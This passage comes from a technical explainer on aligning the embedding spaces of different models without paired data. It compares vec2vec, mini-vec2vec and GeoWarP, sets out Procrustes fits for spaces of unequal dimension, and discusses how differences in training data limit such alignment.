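The averages in the sixth step are called pseudo-pairs because they replace known pairs. The target sample does not contain the true counterpart of a source vector, but averaging the vectors of 50 sentences with similar content gives an estimate of where it would lie. If the neighbourhood is very large, the estimate becomes too imprecise.

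Dar also tried fitting the matrix to the matched centres without the individual vectors. The first map was worse, but the refinement made up for it. A worse first map is expected because 20 centres span at most 20 of the 768 dimensions, and the centres from different runs largely repeat each other.

The first refinement stage is a version of iterative closest point. It maps 10,000 source vectors into the target space, pairs each with the average of its 50 nearest target vectors, and fits a new matrix to these pairs. It then averages the new matrix with the old one and repeats 50 to 100 times. An average of orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so the final map preserves distances only approximately.

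The second stage divides the source vectors into 500 clusters, maps the centres into the target space, and uses them as the starting centres for k-means there. K-means then moves each centre to the middle of the nearby target vectors, which gives 500 new pairs for a final Procrustes fit. One round improved the map, but Dar found that further rounds made it slightly worse.

Most of the improvement came from the first stage. Across the 20 directions between five text models, the mean cosine of the centred vectors was 0.22 to 0.44 after the initial fit and 0.48 to 0.70 after the first stage. The second stage changed it by at most 0.02. Repeated runs ended at almost the same cosine even when their initial fits differed.

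### Minutes instead of days

Dar tested mini-vec2vec on the five text models that Jha and colleagues used, with 60,000 sentences from Natural Questions. Dar set aside 8,192 sentences for testing and divided the rest between the two models in each pair. Top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 20 directions, and the mean rank was never above 1.10.

mini-vec2vec made its biggest gains where vec2vec was weakest. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.98 when mapping gtr to e5, and from 0.82 to 0.96 in reverse. vec2vec remained better when mapping stella to gtr, at 1.00 against 0.96. The comparison probably favors vec2vec, since its results come from the best of several runs and mini-vec2vec's are averages over three.

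Mini-vec2vec runs in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with days on a GPU for vec2vec, and uses far fewer texts. Vec2vec's neural networks were not necessary for these models, because a single matrix translates between them at least as well in nearly every direction.

mini-vec2vec sometimes fails on gtr and gte. With 20 clusters it often settled on a worse map, with a top-1 accuracy of about 0.90 and a mean rank of 5 to 10. Dar therefore used 30 clusters for this pair, which made the failures rarer but did not eliminate them from gtr to gte. They are mild compared with a failed run of vec2vec, whose translations can be no better than chance.

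### GeoWarP: a better solver and one-to-one matches

Like mini-vec2vec, GeoWarP matches clusters, but it replaces most of the other parts of the method. In each of 30 repetitions, it draws up to 10,000 vectors from each space, divides each sample into 30 clusters, and finds the match between cluster centres that gives the highest CKA. The order of the centres affects only the numerator of CKA, so finding the match is again a quadratic assignment problem.

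Schnaus and colleagues solve it with an existing program, MPOpt, and an added local search. On a benchmark for matching image classes to their names, this method found the provably best match for up to 40 classes, and took 45 seconds for 30 classes.

GeoWarP then combines the 30 matches. Let the rows of A_s and B_s be the matched centres from repetition s. Their average cross-product is

M = (1/900) Σₛ A_sᵀB_s

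where 900 is the number of matched pairs of centres. M has the same form as the matrix XᵀY in the Procrustes formula, with matched centres in place of known pairs. It also gives a score for any source vector x and target vector y:

xMyᵀ = average of (x·a)(y·b) over all matched centres a and b

The score is high when x and y are close to the same landmarks and far from the same others. Linear assignment uses these scores to match individual source and target vectors one to one, in blocks of 10,000 to save time. A Procrustes fit to the matched vectors gives the first rotation.

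The refinement consists of 100 rounds of Wasserstein Procrustes, each on a new batch of 10,000 vectors from each space.

Schnaus and colleagues compared several ways of finding the first match, keeping the later steps the same and leaving out the refinement. The table gives FOSCTTM for gtr and gte, and for an image model (DINOv2) with captions embedded by a language model (Qwen3-8B):

| First match | gtr and gte | Images and captions |
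|---|---|---|
| Principal axes | 0.503 | 0.265 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein, random start | 0.455 | 0.432 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein, uniform start | 0.527 | 0.316 |
| 30 cluster centres, 2-opt | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| 30 cluster centres, MPOpt | 0.000 | 0.076 |

For the text models, every method that did not use clusters scored close to chance (0.5). Changing the solver removed the remaining errors on gtr and gte, the pair on which mini-vec2vec sometimes fails. Those failures therefore seem to come from imperfect matches between cluster centres rather than a lack of information in the data.

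Repeating the clustering also helped. With a single clustering, FOSCTTM for gtr and gte averaged 0.103 and varied widely between runs, compared with 0.0003 for 30 clusterings. The refinement made no difference to this pair, but it lowered FOSCTTM for images and captions from 0.076 to 0.020. Starting from the same match, mini-vec2vec's two refinement stages reached 0.046.

### Comparing the three methods

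Schnaus and colleagues ran all three methods on ten pairs of text models, with 250,000 passages for each model and five random seeds. They also ran them on 21 pairs of image and language models:

| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec | GeoWarP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of map | Neural network | Nearly orthogonal matrix | Orthogonal matrix |
| Source of the first match | Adversarial training | Cluster centres, 2-opt | Cluster centres, MPOpt |
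| Mean FOSCTTM, text models | 0.409 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Mean rank from gtr to gte, out of 8,192 | 4,333 | 20.6 | 1.1 |
| Mean FOSCTTM, images and captions | Close to chance | 0.223 | 0.154 |

vec2vec did much worse here than in its own paper. One reason is that these figures average over all seeds, while Jha and colleagues reported their best runs. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because nearly all of their runs succeeded for models with a common base. In the reruns, the mean rank for the three such pairs was between 1,143 and 2,538. The smaller training sets or other differences in the set-up may have contributed, so 0.409 may be too harsh a measure of vec2vec at its best.

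On text, mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP differ mainly in reliability. They perform about equally on most pairs, and mini-vec2vec's mean rank is sometimes slightly better. From gtr to gte, however, mini-vec2vec's mean rank had a standard deviation of 36.5 across seeds, so some runs were good and at least one was poor. GeoWarP's mean rank hardly varied.

Syrota and colleagues tested the methods independently on autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, giving each side a different set of 3,000 images. They looked for each test image's counterpart among 10,000 candidates. GeoWarP's top-1 accuracy was 0.941. Mini-vec2vec's was 0.849 and again varied much more between runs. vec2vec stayed near chance, even though they had used the test pairs to select its best run.

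Those autoencoders shared a prior, the distribution that training pushes the vectors towards. When the two priors differed, accuracy fell to 0.571 for GeoWarP and 0.393 for mini-vec2vec. On pictures of clothing, it fell to 0.065 for the better of the two methods. No search for a rotation could have done much better there, because a rigid map fitted to true pairs reached only 0.071.

Syrota and colleagues reached 0.871 on the clothing pictures, also without pairs, with a nonlinear map and a different measure of distance. They measure the distance between two vectors by how much the decoded image changes along the path between them. This distance is approximately the same in both autoencoders, even when one's vectors are stretched relative to the other's. The experiments rely on decoders, which text-embedding models usually don't have.

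### Images and captions without pairs

The image–caption results above come from seven vision models and three language models. Schnaus and colleagues took photographs from half of the MS COCO collection and captions from the other half, so no photograph's own caption was in the training data. They tested the maps on 40,504 other photographs. GeoWarP did better than mini-vec2vec for 17 of the 21 model pairs.

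The average FOSCTTM of 0.154 is still far above CLIP's 0.0006. Even for DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, where GeoWarP reached 0.020, about 800 wrong captions are closer to a typical photograph than the right one, compared with about 24 for CLIP.

The maps are more useful for recognising broad categories. One can classify an image by mapping its vector into the language space and choosing the nearest class name. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this was right 47.4% of the time on average, against 10% for guessing. On two sets with 100 classes, the right class was among the nearest five for 30.1% and 26.5% of the images, against 5% for guessing.

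The match is coarse largely because the spaces are only coarsely similar. Schnaus and colleagues found that the arrangement of cluster centres is much more similar between image and text models than the arrangement of points within a cluster.

GeoWarP also worked when the photographs and captions came from different collections. With photographs from MS COCO and paragraph-long descriptions from another dataset, the average FOSCTTM was 0.236. Most pairs of models did about as well as before, and the decline came mainly from Qwen3-8B. Its vectors are made by prompting the model to imagine the described scene and averaging over the text it then writes. This adds visual detail to a short caption, but a long description already contains that detail.

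*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, the paper on the few-pair method mentioned earlier, reports that Gromov–Wasserstein, Wasserstein Procrustes and iterative closest point all gave near-random results on photographs and captions without pairs, and concludes that some pairs are necessary. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because the paper tried neither mini-vec2vec nor GeoWarP, and the table of first matches shows how much the clusters matter. It also uses a stricter measure, which counts how often the right caption is among the first few of 400. A map with a FOSCTTM of 0.154 would place the right caption around 60th on average.

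### Scientific data and CKA

Schnaus and colleagues then applied GeoWarP, with the same settings, to data from biology, medicine, chemistry and astronomy. On blood cells measured in two ways, its FOSCTTM was 0.089, compared with 0.121 for SCOT+, a method designed for such data. On brain scans of different people looking at photographs, it was 0.033, about the same as for a specialised method (0.035).

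Other data could not be aligned at all. The table shows ten of the 14 kinds of data in the comparison, along with the CKA between the two spaces:

| Spaces | CKA | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of the forces between atoms | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Two text models | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans of two people | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Gene activity and DNA accessibility in blood cells | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Gene activity and surface proteins in cells | 0.96 | 0.22 |
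| Gene activity in human and mouse cells | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Tissue images and gene activity | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Mass spectra and molecules | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Magnetic brain recordings and words | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Galaxy images and their spectra | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Across all 14, CKA explained 69% of the variance in FOSCTTM. For the image and language models it explained 73%, more than any of the three other similarity measures the researchers tried. The next best, which counts how many nearest neighbours two spaces share, explained 40%.

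CKA is more informative when it is low. Alignment was near chance for all six kinds of data with a CKA of 0.25 or less, but a high CKA does not guarantee good alignment. Brain scans and tissue images both have a CKA of 0.62, yet brain scans can be aligned well and tissue images hardly at all. Gene activity and surface proteins had the highest CKA in the table, but their FOSCTTM varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.13. Some of the CKA values are uncertain because they come from fewer than 200 pairs.

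GeoWarP is the wrong tool when a single model can embed both kinds of data. Schnaus and colleagues tested five such cases, including ordinary and thermal photographs. Centring and normalising the vectors without mapping them did better than GeoWarP in four cases and practically tied in the fifth. For recordings of two speakers reading the same sentences, FOSCTTM was 0.000 without a map and 0.265 with GeoWarP.

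### What a few known pairs add

GeoWarP can also use known pairs. It adds them to the cluster centres as landmarks with fixed matches, which help it choose between possible matches for the other centres. It also includes the known pairs in every Procrustes fit, where their total weight is about the same as that of all the inferred matches.

Schnaus and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B with up to 1,000 photographs and their captions. With 20 pairs or fewer, GeoWarP's FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best of seven existing methods. The ratio fell to 5.4 with 50 pairs and 3.2 with 100. With 1,000 pairs, a plain Procrustes fit nearly matched GeoWarP. Six of the seven methods needed between 100 and 500 pairs to match what GeoWarP achieved with none, and the seventh never did.

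To make the effect visible, the researchers trained an image generator that takes DINOv2 vectors as input, without using any text. They then gave it captions that GeoWarP had mapped into DINOv2's space. When GeoWarP used no pairs, the pictures usually showed the right kind of object and scene but missed many details. An automatic test measured how often the pictures matched the captions on questions about what the captions describe. The score was 55% without pairs and 62% with 100 pairs, compared with 84% for real photographs. A linear map fitted to the same 100 pairs scored 51%.

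*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* gives separate evidence that unpaired data help when some pairs are known. With 500 pairs, its method found the right caption among 400 for 36.6% of photographs, compared with 22.1% for the same networks trained on the pairs alone. It made no difference whether the unpaired text included the captions of the unpaired photographs. The advantage over training on pairs alone disappeared at around 8,000 pairs. The paper does not compare its method with GeoWarP.

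### Judging the result without pairs

CKA needs paired inputs, so a user without pairs can't use it to check whether an alignment has worked. A user with enough pairs to estimate CKA can test the map on them directly. CKA is therefore most useful for deciding beforehand whether to try aligning a kind of data, based on similar models for which pairs exist. Schnaus and colleagues say that finding a reliable test of an alignment without pairs is an open problem.

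As a partial substitute, Syrota and colleagues set some vectors aside, map them, and count how many form mutual nearest neighbours with a vector in the other space, meaning that each is the other's nearest. A better map should produce more of these pairs, so the count helps in choosing between maps. It does not show that the best of them is right, because even a perfect map leaves some vectors unmatched when the samples are different.

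Such a score is also unreliable when the data are nearly symmetric. On photographs of faces, Syrota and colleagues' method failed in 7 of 35 runs, each time by mapping faces to their mirror images. In those runs, the nearest vector belonged to the mirrored photograph at least 87% of the time and to the original at most 11% of the time. Mirror-image faces are about as common as the originals and lie at the same distances from one another, so the wrong map fits the unpaired data almost as well as the right one.

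A map can swap clusters in the same way. In a typical GeoWarP run on cells from four laboratory cell lines, the map separated all four lines correctly but swapped two of them.

Agreement between repeated runs does not show that the alignment is correct either. For galaxy images and spectra, all five seeds gave a FOSCTTM of about 0.57, which is slightly worse than chance.

Five known pairs held out of the fitting would be enough to detect a completely wrong map. If such a map ranks the true counterparts at random, the chance that all five land in the top tenth of the candidates is 1 in 100,000.

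## When the two spaces have different dimensions

The Procrustes fit requires both sets of vectors to have the same number of dimensions, but text-embedding models produce vectors with anywhere from 312 to 4,096. A smaller embedding space fits inside a larger one without distortion, just as a line fits inside a plane. Mapping a larger space into a smaller one usually loses part of the source's geometry.

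### Fitting a small space into a large one

The simplest method is to append zeros to the shorter vectors until the dimensions match. This preserves the dot products within each space, so the geometry stays the same, and one can then fit a square orthogonal matrix as before. Maystre and colleagues did this in their retrieval experiments with seven text models.

A semi-orthogonal matrix has the same effect without the zeros. If the source has d₁ dimensions and the target has d₂, with d₁ < d₂, it is a matrix R with d₁ rows and d₂ columns whose rows have length one and are perpendicular to one another, so that RRᵀ = I. For row vectors u and v,

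(uR)·(vR) = uRRᵀvᵀ = u·v

The fit works as it does for square matrices. M = XᵀY now has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, and its decomposition UΣVᵀ has only d₁ singular values, so V has d₁ columns. The best semi-orthogonal matrix is again

R = UVᵀ

Gupta and colleagues use this formula, and so does *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (Ricci, Biondi and Pernici, 2026). The formula gives the same map as padding, because the extra rows of the square matrix only multiply zeros.

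For example, suppose the source points −1, 0 and 1 on a line correspond to (−0.6, −0.8), (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in the plane. Then M = [1.2, 1.6], its only singular value is 2, and R = [0.6, 0.8]. This matrix maps the line to a slanted line in the plane and sends all three points exactly to their targets.

### Fitting a large space into a small one

When d₁ > d₂, the columns of R, rather than its rows, are perpendicular unit vectors, so RᵀR = I. The matrix keeps d₂ perpendicular directions of the source space and drops the rest. In the example, the reverse map (x, y) → 0.6x + 0.8y returns the three points to −1, 0 and 1, but it also sends (0.8, −0.6) to 0, even though that point is at distance 1 from the origin. The map preserves all distances only if the source points lie in an affine subspace of dimension d₂ or less and R keeps the directions of that subspace.

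The fit also changes in a less obvious way. Expanding the squared error gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖XR‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM) + ‖Y‖²

In the earlier cases, ‖XR‖ equalled ‖X‖, so minimizing the squared error only required maximizing the trace. When the dimensions differ, ‖XR‖ depends on which directions R keeps, so UVᵀ still gives the largest total dot product but generally not the smallest squared error. *A generalized power iteration method for solving quadratic problem* (2017) calls minimizing this error the unbalanced Procrustes problem and solves it by iteration. Ricci and colleagues use UVᵀ in both directions, which is reasonable for search because search depends on dot products.

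### Two proofs of the limit

The first proof uses points that are all equally far apart. Suppose that p₀, …, p_m lie in k dimensions and that every two of them are 1 apart. Let vᵢ = pᵢ − p₀. Each vᵢ has length 1, and the formula that recovers dot products from distances gives vᵢ·vⱼ = ½ for i ≠ j. For any numbers c₁, …, c_m,

‖c₁v₁ + … + c_mv_m‖² = ½(c₁² + … + c_m²) + ½(c₁ + … + c_m)²

The right-hand side is zero only if every cᵢ is zero, so the m vectors are linearly independent. A k-dimensional space can contain at most k linearly independent vectors, and therefore at most k + 1 equidistant points. A regular simplex of 769 points fits in 768 dimensions, but no map into 512 dimensions preserves all its distances.

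The second proof measures the loss for a rotation. Let X be centred with D dimensions, and let λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_D be its squared singular values, each of which is n times the variance along one principal axis. Pad the k-dimensional targets with zeros and fit a square orthogonal matrix Q. Its first k columns form R, and its other columns form a matrix N that holds the dropped directions. The squared error splits into two parts:

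‖XQ − [Y 0]‖² = ‖XR − Y‖² + ‖XN‖²

The second part is a weighted sum, w₁λ₁ + … + w_Dλ_D, where wⱼ is the share of the j-th principal axis that lies in the dropped directions. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and together they add up to D − k. The sum is smallest when the full weight falls on the smallest λs, so

‖XQ − [Y 0]‖² ≥ λ_{k+1} + … + λ_D

If the variances along the four principal axes are 4, 3, 2 and 1, a map into two dimensions loses at least 2 + 1 out of 10, or 30 per cent of the total variance. Dropping the two axes with the most variance would lose 70 per cent.

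The bound measures how much of the source's geometry the map loses. It does not limit how closely the mapped vectors match the target's. If the smaller model's vectors contain exactly what R keeps, ‖XR − Y‖ is zero even when ‖XN‖ is large.

Mapping into a larger space preserves all the distances within the source but usually misses part of the target's variance. For example, a two-dimensional source mapped into a four-dimensional space with variances 4, 3, 2 and 1 can reproduce at most 70 per cent of the target's total variance.

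### How many dimensions the data use

The number of dimensions in an embedding space is a poor guide to how much would be lost by removing some of them. If the 400 smallest principal-component variances of a 768-dimensional space are close to zero, projecting onto the other 368 components loses almost none of the variance.

In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings from several text models. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways a point can move while staying among the data. They embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts and divided each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, this ratio exceeds t with probability t^(−d), so its median is 2 on a line but only about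 1.02 in 40 dimensions.

For embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions, estimates of intrinsic dimension ranged from about 11 to 81. They depended on the instruction given with the text. For gte-Qwen2, the estimate was 11 with instructions for clustering and 38 with instructions for judging similarity. E5-small and E5-large, whose vectors have 384 and 1,024 entries, had almost equal estimates of about 42 for search queries.

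A low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee that a rotation into few dimensions will work. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 but needs two dimensions, and a curve that twists enough can extend in all 768 directions. The error bound depends on the variances along straight axes, which intrinsic dimension does not measure. For example, keeping only the first 128 entries of E5-large's embeddings, about three times their intrinsic dimension, lowered the model's clustering score by about 13 points.

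Other models' embeddings can be shortened considerably with little loss in performance. Reducing gte-Qwen2's embeddings from 3,584 entries to 512 lowered its retrieval score by only about 1.5 points, although the test searched reduced collections of documents. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues found in 2025 that deleting up to half of the entries at random did little harm to retrieval or classification. Random deletion presumably works because ordinary training spreads information over all the entries.

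### Why search can survive the loss

Much of the squared error included in the bound may be uniform shrinkage, which does not affect a ranking. For example, projecting a regular simplex of 769 points onto 512 random directions removes a third of its squared size. The projected distances typically differ from their average by only about 2 per cent, so multiplying them all by 1.22 nearly restores the original distances.

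A search can also tolerate some uneven errors. Suppose the right document has a cosine of 0.80 with the query and the runner-up has 0.60. If reducing the dimension changes each cosine by at most 0.05, the right document still comes first. But documents in tenth and eleventh place, with cosines of 0.412 and 0.410, can easily change places.

*Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan, 2026) measured how reducing the dimension of embeddings changes nearest neighbours and search quality. It used MiniLM, a 384-dimensional text model, with 300 scientific claims and a collection of 5,183 documents. Cutting the vectors to their 128 strongest principal components replaced about 22 per cent of the ten documents nearest to a claim, but lowered nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality, by only 0.034. Cutting them to 32 components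 replaced 51 per cent and lowered nDCG@10 by 0.192.

Individual texts varied widely around this average. Across eight combinations of model and cutting method, texts kept more of their neighbours when more of their vector lay in the retained directions. They also kept more when their nearest neighbours were clearly closer than the next-nearest.

For a search between two models, it makes no difference which space one maps into the other. If R maps the larger space into the smaller, Rᵀ maps the smaller into the larger, and

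(xR)·y = x·(yRᵀ)

Mapping the queries down therefore gives the same scores as mapping the stored documents up. Ricci and colleagues point out that the dropped part of a query could not have affected these scores, since the smaller model's vectors, once mapped up, have no component in those directions. The projection shortens the query, but this multiplies all its scores by the same number and so doesn't change their order. Mapping documents down shortens each one by a different factor, so one should normalise them again before ranking.

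The direction matters for programs that use the vector itself, such as classifiers, and for steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations.

### Lost dimensions do not predict lost accuracy

Ricci and colleagues tested upgrades of image-and-text search in which the stored vectors come from an old model and the queries from a new one. They fitted each map to 12,637 captions. The table shows how often the first result was right on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, using the old model's queries and then the new model's mapped queries:

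| New model → old model | Dimensions | Finding captions for images, old → mapped | Finding images for captions, old → mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 → CLIP ViT-B/32 | 768 → 512 | 40.6 → 42.9 | 21.7 → 21.5 |
| SigLIP2 → CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1,152 → 512 | 40.6 → 42.8 | 21.7 → 23.6 |
| SigLIP1 → CLIP ViT-H/14 | 1,152 → 1,024 | 59.4 → 60.5 | 43.1 → 29.9 |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP1 | 1,152 → 1,152 | 58.1 → 45.5 | 39.4 → 46.3 |

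The second pair drops more than half of its dimensions, yet both scores improve. The third pair drops only a ninth, and its image search gets much worse. The last pair drops none and still loses 12.6 points in one direction. The models also differ in training data, size and quality, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, but dimension is evidently not the main factor here.

Ricci and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by combining the mapped query with the old model's vector for the same query, using a point on the arc between the two. For SigLIP2 and CLIP ViT-B/32, this raised the first score from 42.8 to 51.0. The combined query beat the old model in 85 of 90 comparisons, while the mapped query alone did so in 45. The method requires running every query through both models.

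### Matryoshka models share their leading coordinates

Some models are trained so that their vectors can be shortened. Matryoshka training applies the loss to several prefixes of each vector as well as to the whole, so that the first 64 or 128 entries work as an embedding on their own. Recent models such as Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding use it.

This training removes part of the freedom to rotate. A rotation that mixes the first coordinate with the 700th changes the dot products of the short prefixes, and so changes the loss. A rotation is certain to preserve the loss only if it doesn't mix coordinates from different blocks, where each block runs from the end of one prefix to the end of the next. With prefixes of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768 entries, such rotations have 77,440 free parameters, about a quarter of the 294,528 for an unrestricted rotation.

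The leading coordinates of two Matryoshka models should therefore hold similar information, even if each model has rotated them differently. Maystre and colleagues found that the Procrustes fit between two such models typically aligns the first 16 to 32 dimensions of one with the leading dimensions of the other. This suggests that cutting both models' embeddings to the same length would keep largely corresponding information, though the shortened embeddings would still need to be aligned by rotation. The two models they show, nomic and gte-base, both have 768 dimensions, so the result does not test embeddings of different lengths.

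Keeping a prefix of each vector can also preserve neighbours better than reducing it with principal components. When Loganathan and colleagues reduced nomic from 768 dimensions to 128, the first 128 coordinates kept 60 per cent of each sentence's ten nearest neighbours, while principal components kept 49 per cent. Principal components retain the most variance possible, but this doesn't guarantee that they preserve neighbours. Principal component analysis also centres the vectors, which may itself change some neighbours.

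### Choosing a remedy

When the matching pairs are known, padding or a semi-orthogonal fit is the natural first choice because it discards nothing before comparing the spaces. GeoWarP, by Schnaus and colleagues, takes this approach and always maps the space with fewer dimensions into the other.

Reducing both spaces to the same number of principal components is riskier than a semi-orthogonal fit, because it chooses directions by their variance in one space, whether or not the other space shares them. Suppose the source has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and the target contains only the second. Reducing the source to one principal component discards the coordinate they share, while a semi-orthogonal fit keeps it and matches the target perfectly.

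Reducing dimensions is still useful for aligning several models without treating one as the reference. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reduces five models to a common dimension, then repeatedly rotates each one towards their average. Matching accuracy stopped improving at 200 dimensions because the researchers had fitted the maps to only 128 inputs, though the limit first looked like a property of the models. Centred vectors for 128 inputs span at most 127 dimensions, so components beyond that could add nothing.

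Cutting all embeddings to the same number of dimensions can also serve as a control, because larger models often have longer vectors, which give a fitted linear map more coordinates to use. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) compares the embeddings of data from different surveys and tracks how their agreement changes with model size within each model family. Agreement rose faster with size after fitting a ridge regression between the surveys' embeddings than before. This was still true in all five model families when the embeddings were cut to 256 dimensions, so longer vectors did not fully explain the difference.

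*Lost in Embeddings* (2025) illustrates the limits of reducing dimension with principal component analysis and then fitting a Procrustes rotation. It compares image vectors before and after a layer that changes their dimension and passes them to a language model. A trained nonlinear network reconstructed the original vectors with much lower error than this method did. The comparison does not separate the error caused by reducing the dimension from the error caused by allowing only a rotation.

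Describing each point by its similarities to a set of landmarks gives vectors of the same length in both spaces, because each vector has one entry per landmark. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* recommends this method for models with different architectures. It has the same drawbacks as when the dimensions are equal.

A learned shared space, such as the one in vec2vec, accepts vectors of any dimension, but it needs more data than a rotation does and constrains the map less. CKA and Gromov–Wasserstein also work with unequal dimensions, but neither converts a vector from one space into a vector in the other.

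### The missing experiment

Few experiments appear to change only the dimension. Gupta and colleagues came close when they aligned two of OpenAI's CLIP models, which have 512 and 768 dimensions and probably share their training data. A semi-orthogonal map fitted to images kept classification accuracy high and also aligned the text vectors well. However, the 768-dimensional model also has a bigger network and divides images into smaller patches. vec2vec's weaker results with CLIP don't isolate the effect of dimension either, because the kind of data changes too.

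Truncating a trained model's vectors keeps the data fixed, but it does not show how the space would be arranged if the model had been trained with fewer dimensions. A direct test would be to train one architecture on the same data with output layers of, say, 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, using several random seeds for each width because models of the same width also differ. Comparing the error of maps between widths with the error of maps between seeds at the same width would show how much of the error comes from dimension alone.

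## When the models or the samples come from different data

If two models were trained on different data, such as encyclopedias and medical records, their geometries may differ so much that no rotation fits well, even if their dimensions match. When the geometries are similar, a map fitted without pairs can still go wrong if the two samples differ in content, for example if one model's embeddings are of news stories and the other's are of contracts. Paired data avoid this problem. A map that fits its own samples well may also fail on new inputs that are unlike them, as vec2vec largely did when it moved from Wikipedia passages to medical records.

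If two models' embeddings differed only by a rotation, a rotation fitted to texts that vary in every direction would work for all other texts. Real models differ by more than that, so the best map for one subject may not be the best for another. A narrow sample also leaves the map undetermined in some directions. Fitting the map to inputs like those it will be used on reduces these problems, and more careful sampling can make two samples alike, but neither changes what the models learned.

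### How topic proportions mislead an unpaired match

Suppose that all texts fall into two tight clusters, sport and medicine, and that the target space is the source space after a quarter turn anticlockwise. The source sample is mostly sport and the target sample is mostly medicine:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | (1, 0), 80% of texts | (0, 1), 20% of texts |
| Medicine | (5, 0), 20% of texts | (0, 5), 80% of texts |
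| Mean | (1.8, 0) | (0, 4.2) |
| Sport after centring | (−0.8, 0) | (0, −3.2) |
| Medicine after centring | (3.2, 0) | (0, 0.8) |

The correct rotation moves the source mean to (0, 1.8), but the target mean is at (0, 4.2). When a cluster's share of the sample changes, the mean shifts by the change in share times the distance between the clusters, here 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

A clockwise quarter turn, which is the wrong direction, sends the centred sport cluster to (0, 0.8), where the target has medicine, and the centred medicine cluster to (0, −3.2), where the target has sport. The cluster proportions also match, so the two samples coincide exactly. The correct turn leaves an average squared distance of 3.84 even under the best one-to-one match, so a search for the lowest error chooses the wrong map. Normalising the centred vectors doesn't help, because the wrong turn still fits perfectly.

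Giving both clusters equal weight would put the centres at (3, 0) and (0, 3). This removes the false evidence, but two clusters alone are symmetric, so both turns then fit equally well. With more clusters, the unequal distances between them can show which clusters correspond, and those distances do not depend on the proportions. This may partly explain why GeoWarP still worked when its photographs and captions came from different collections.

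One-to-one matching also produces wrong pairs when the two sets cover the same topics in different proportions. Here, 20% of the source texts and 80% of the target texts are about medicine, and the rest are about sport, so at least 60% of the pairs must match a sport text with a medicine text, even if the rotation is correct.

### Distinctions that the source model does not make

Let f(a) and f(b) be the source model's vectors for two inputs, and g(a) and g(b) the target model's. If f(a) = f(b), every map F gives

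F(f(a)) = F(f(b))

If two inputs a and b share one source vector, any map from source to target gives them the same output, whether it is a rotation or a neural network of any size. If their target vectors are g(a) and g(b), the two squared errors add up to at least ½‖g(a) − g(b)‖², and the sum is smallest when the output is the midpoint between g(a) and g(b). If ten inputs with different target vectors share one source vector, top-1 accuracy on those ten cannot exceed 10%.

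Training data can cause a model to lose the distinction between two inputs. Some word-embedding models replace every word missing from their training data with the same placeholder, so the names of two new drugs get the same vector. More often, a model gives two inputs vectors that are very close but not identical. A rotation doesn't change the distance between them. A linear map can stretch the direction that separates them, but it stretches the noise in that direction by the same factor.

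The loss can be one-sided. A model that distinguishes the two drugs can map into the space of one that does not.

### Film models retrained every month

Maystre and colleagues tested models whose training data differed mildly, as it does between successive retrainings of one model. They trained four models to predict which films a person would rate, using records from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. Each model's training data covered six months, starting one month later than the previous model's. Consecutive models therefore shared five months of data, and the first and last shared three. Each six-month period contained about 600,000 ratings by some 6,000 people.

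The researchers tested whether similar films stayed similar after mapping between models. For each of the 5,000 films with the most ratings, they listed the 100 most similar films according to a later model, mapped the film's vector into the first model's space, and counted how many of the 100 they could find there. The search failed without a map, and the Procrustes fit recovered more of the list than a linear map or any of three methods that changed how the models were trained.

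A rotation might not have fit, because the loss depends on dot products between people and films, and the chosen settings put no penalty on long vectors. The film vectors can stretch without changing the loss if the people's vectors shrink to match, as in word-embedding methods that learn two matrices at once. The rotation did fit, which suggests that training produced similar proportions each time. The vectors had only eight dimensions, so the rotation had 28 free parameters, and there were thousands of shared films to determine them.

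In the other test, classifiers learned to recognise 19 genres from the first model's vectors and then received vectors from later models. The rotation again beat the linear map, but the three methods that changed the later models' training did better than both. One started from the old vectors, one penalised distance from them, and one learned a linear map to them during training. With these methods, the old classifiers even beat classifiers trained afresh on the later model's own vectors, so part of the methods' advantage came from better vectors. Presumably the old vectors carried over information from earlier ratings.

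The last model covers 941 films that the first does not. A map can place them in the first model's space because the last model has vectors for them. But the last model lacks 1,398 of the first model's films, and no map can supply its vectors for those.

### Word translation between distant languages and unlike texts

Larger differences in data defeated some of the early methods for translating words without a dictionary. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues on languages that it had not been tested on. For comparison, they fitted a Procrustes map to words with the same spelling in both languages, such as names. The table shows the percentage of English words for which the first translation was correct:

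| From English to | Without pairs | Starting from identical words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
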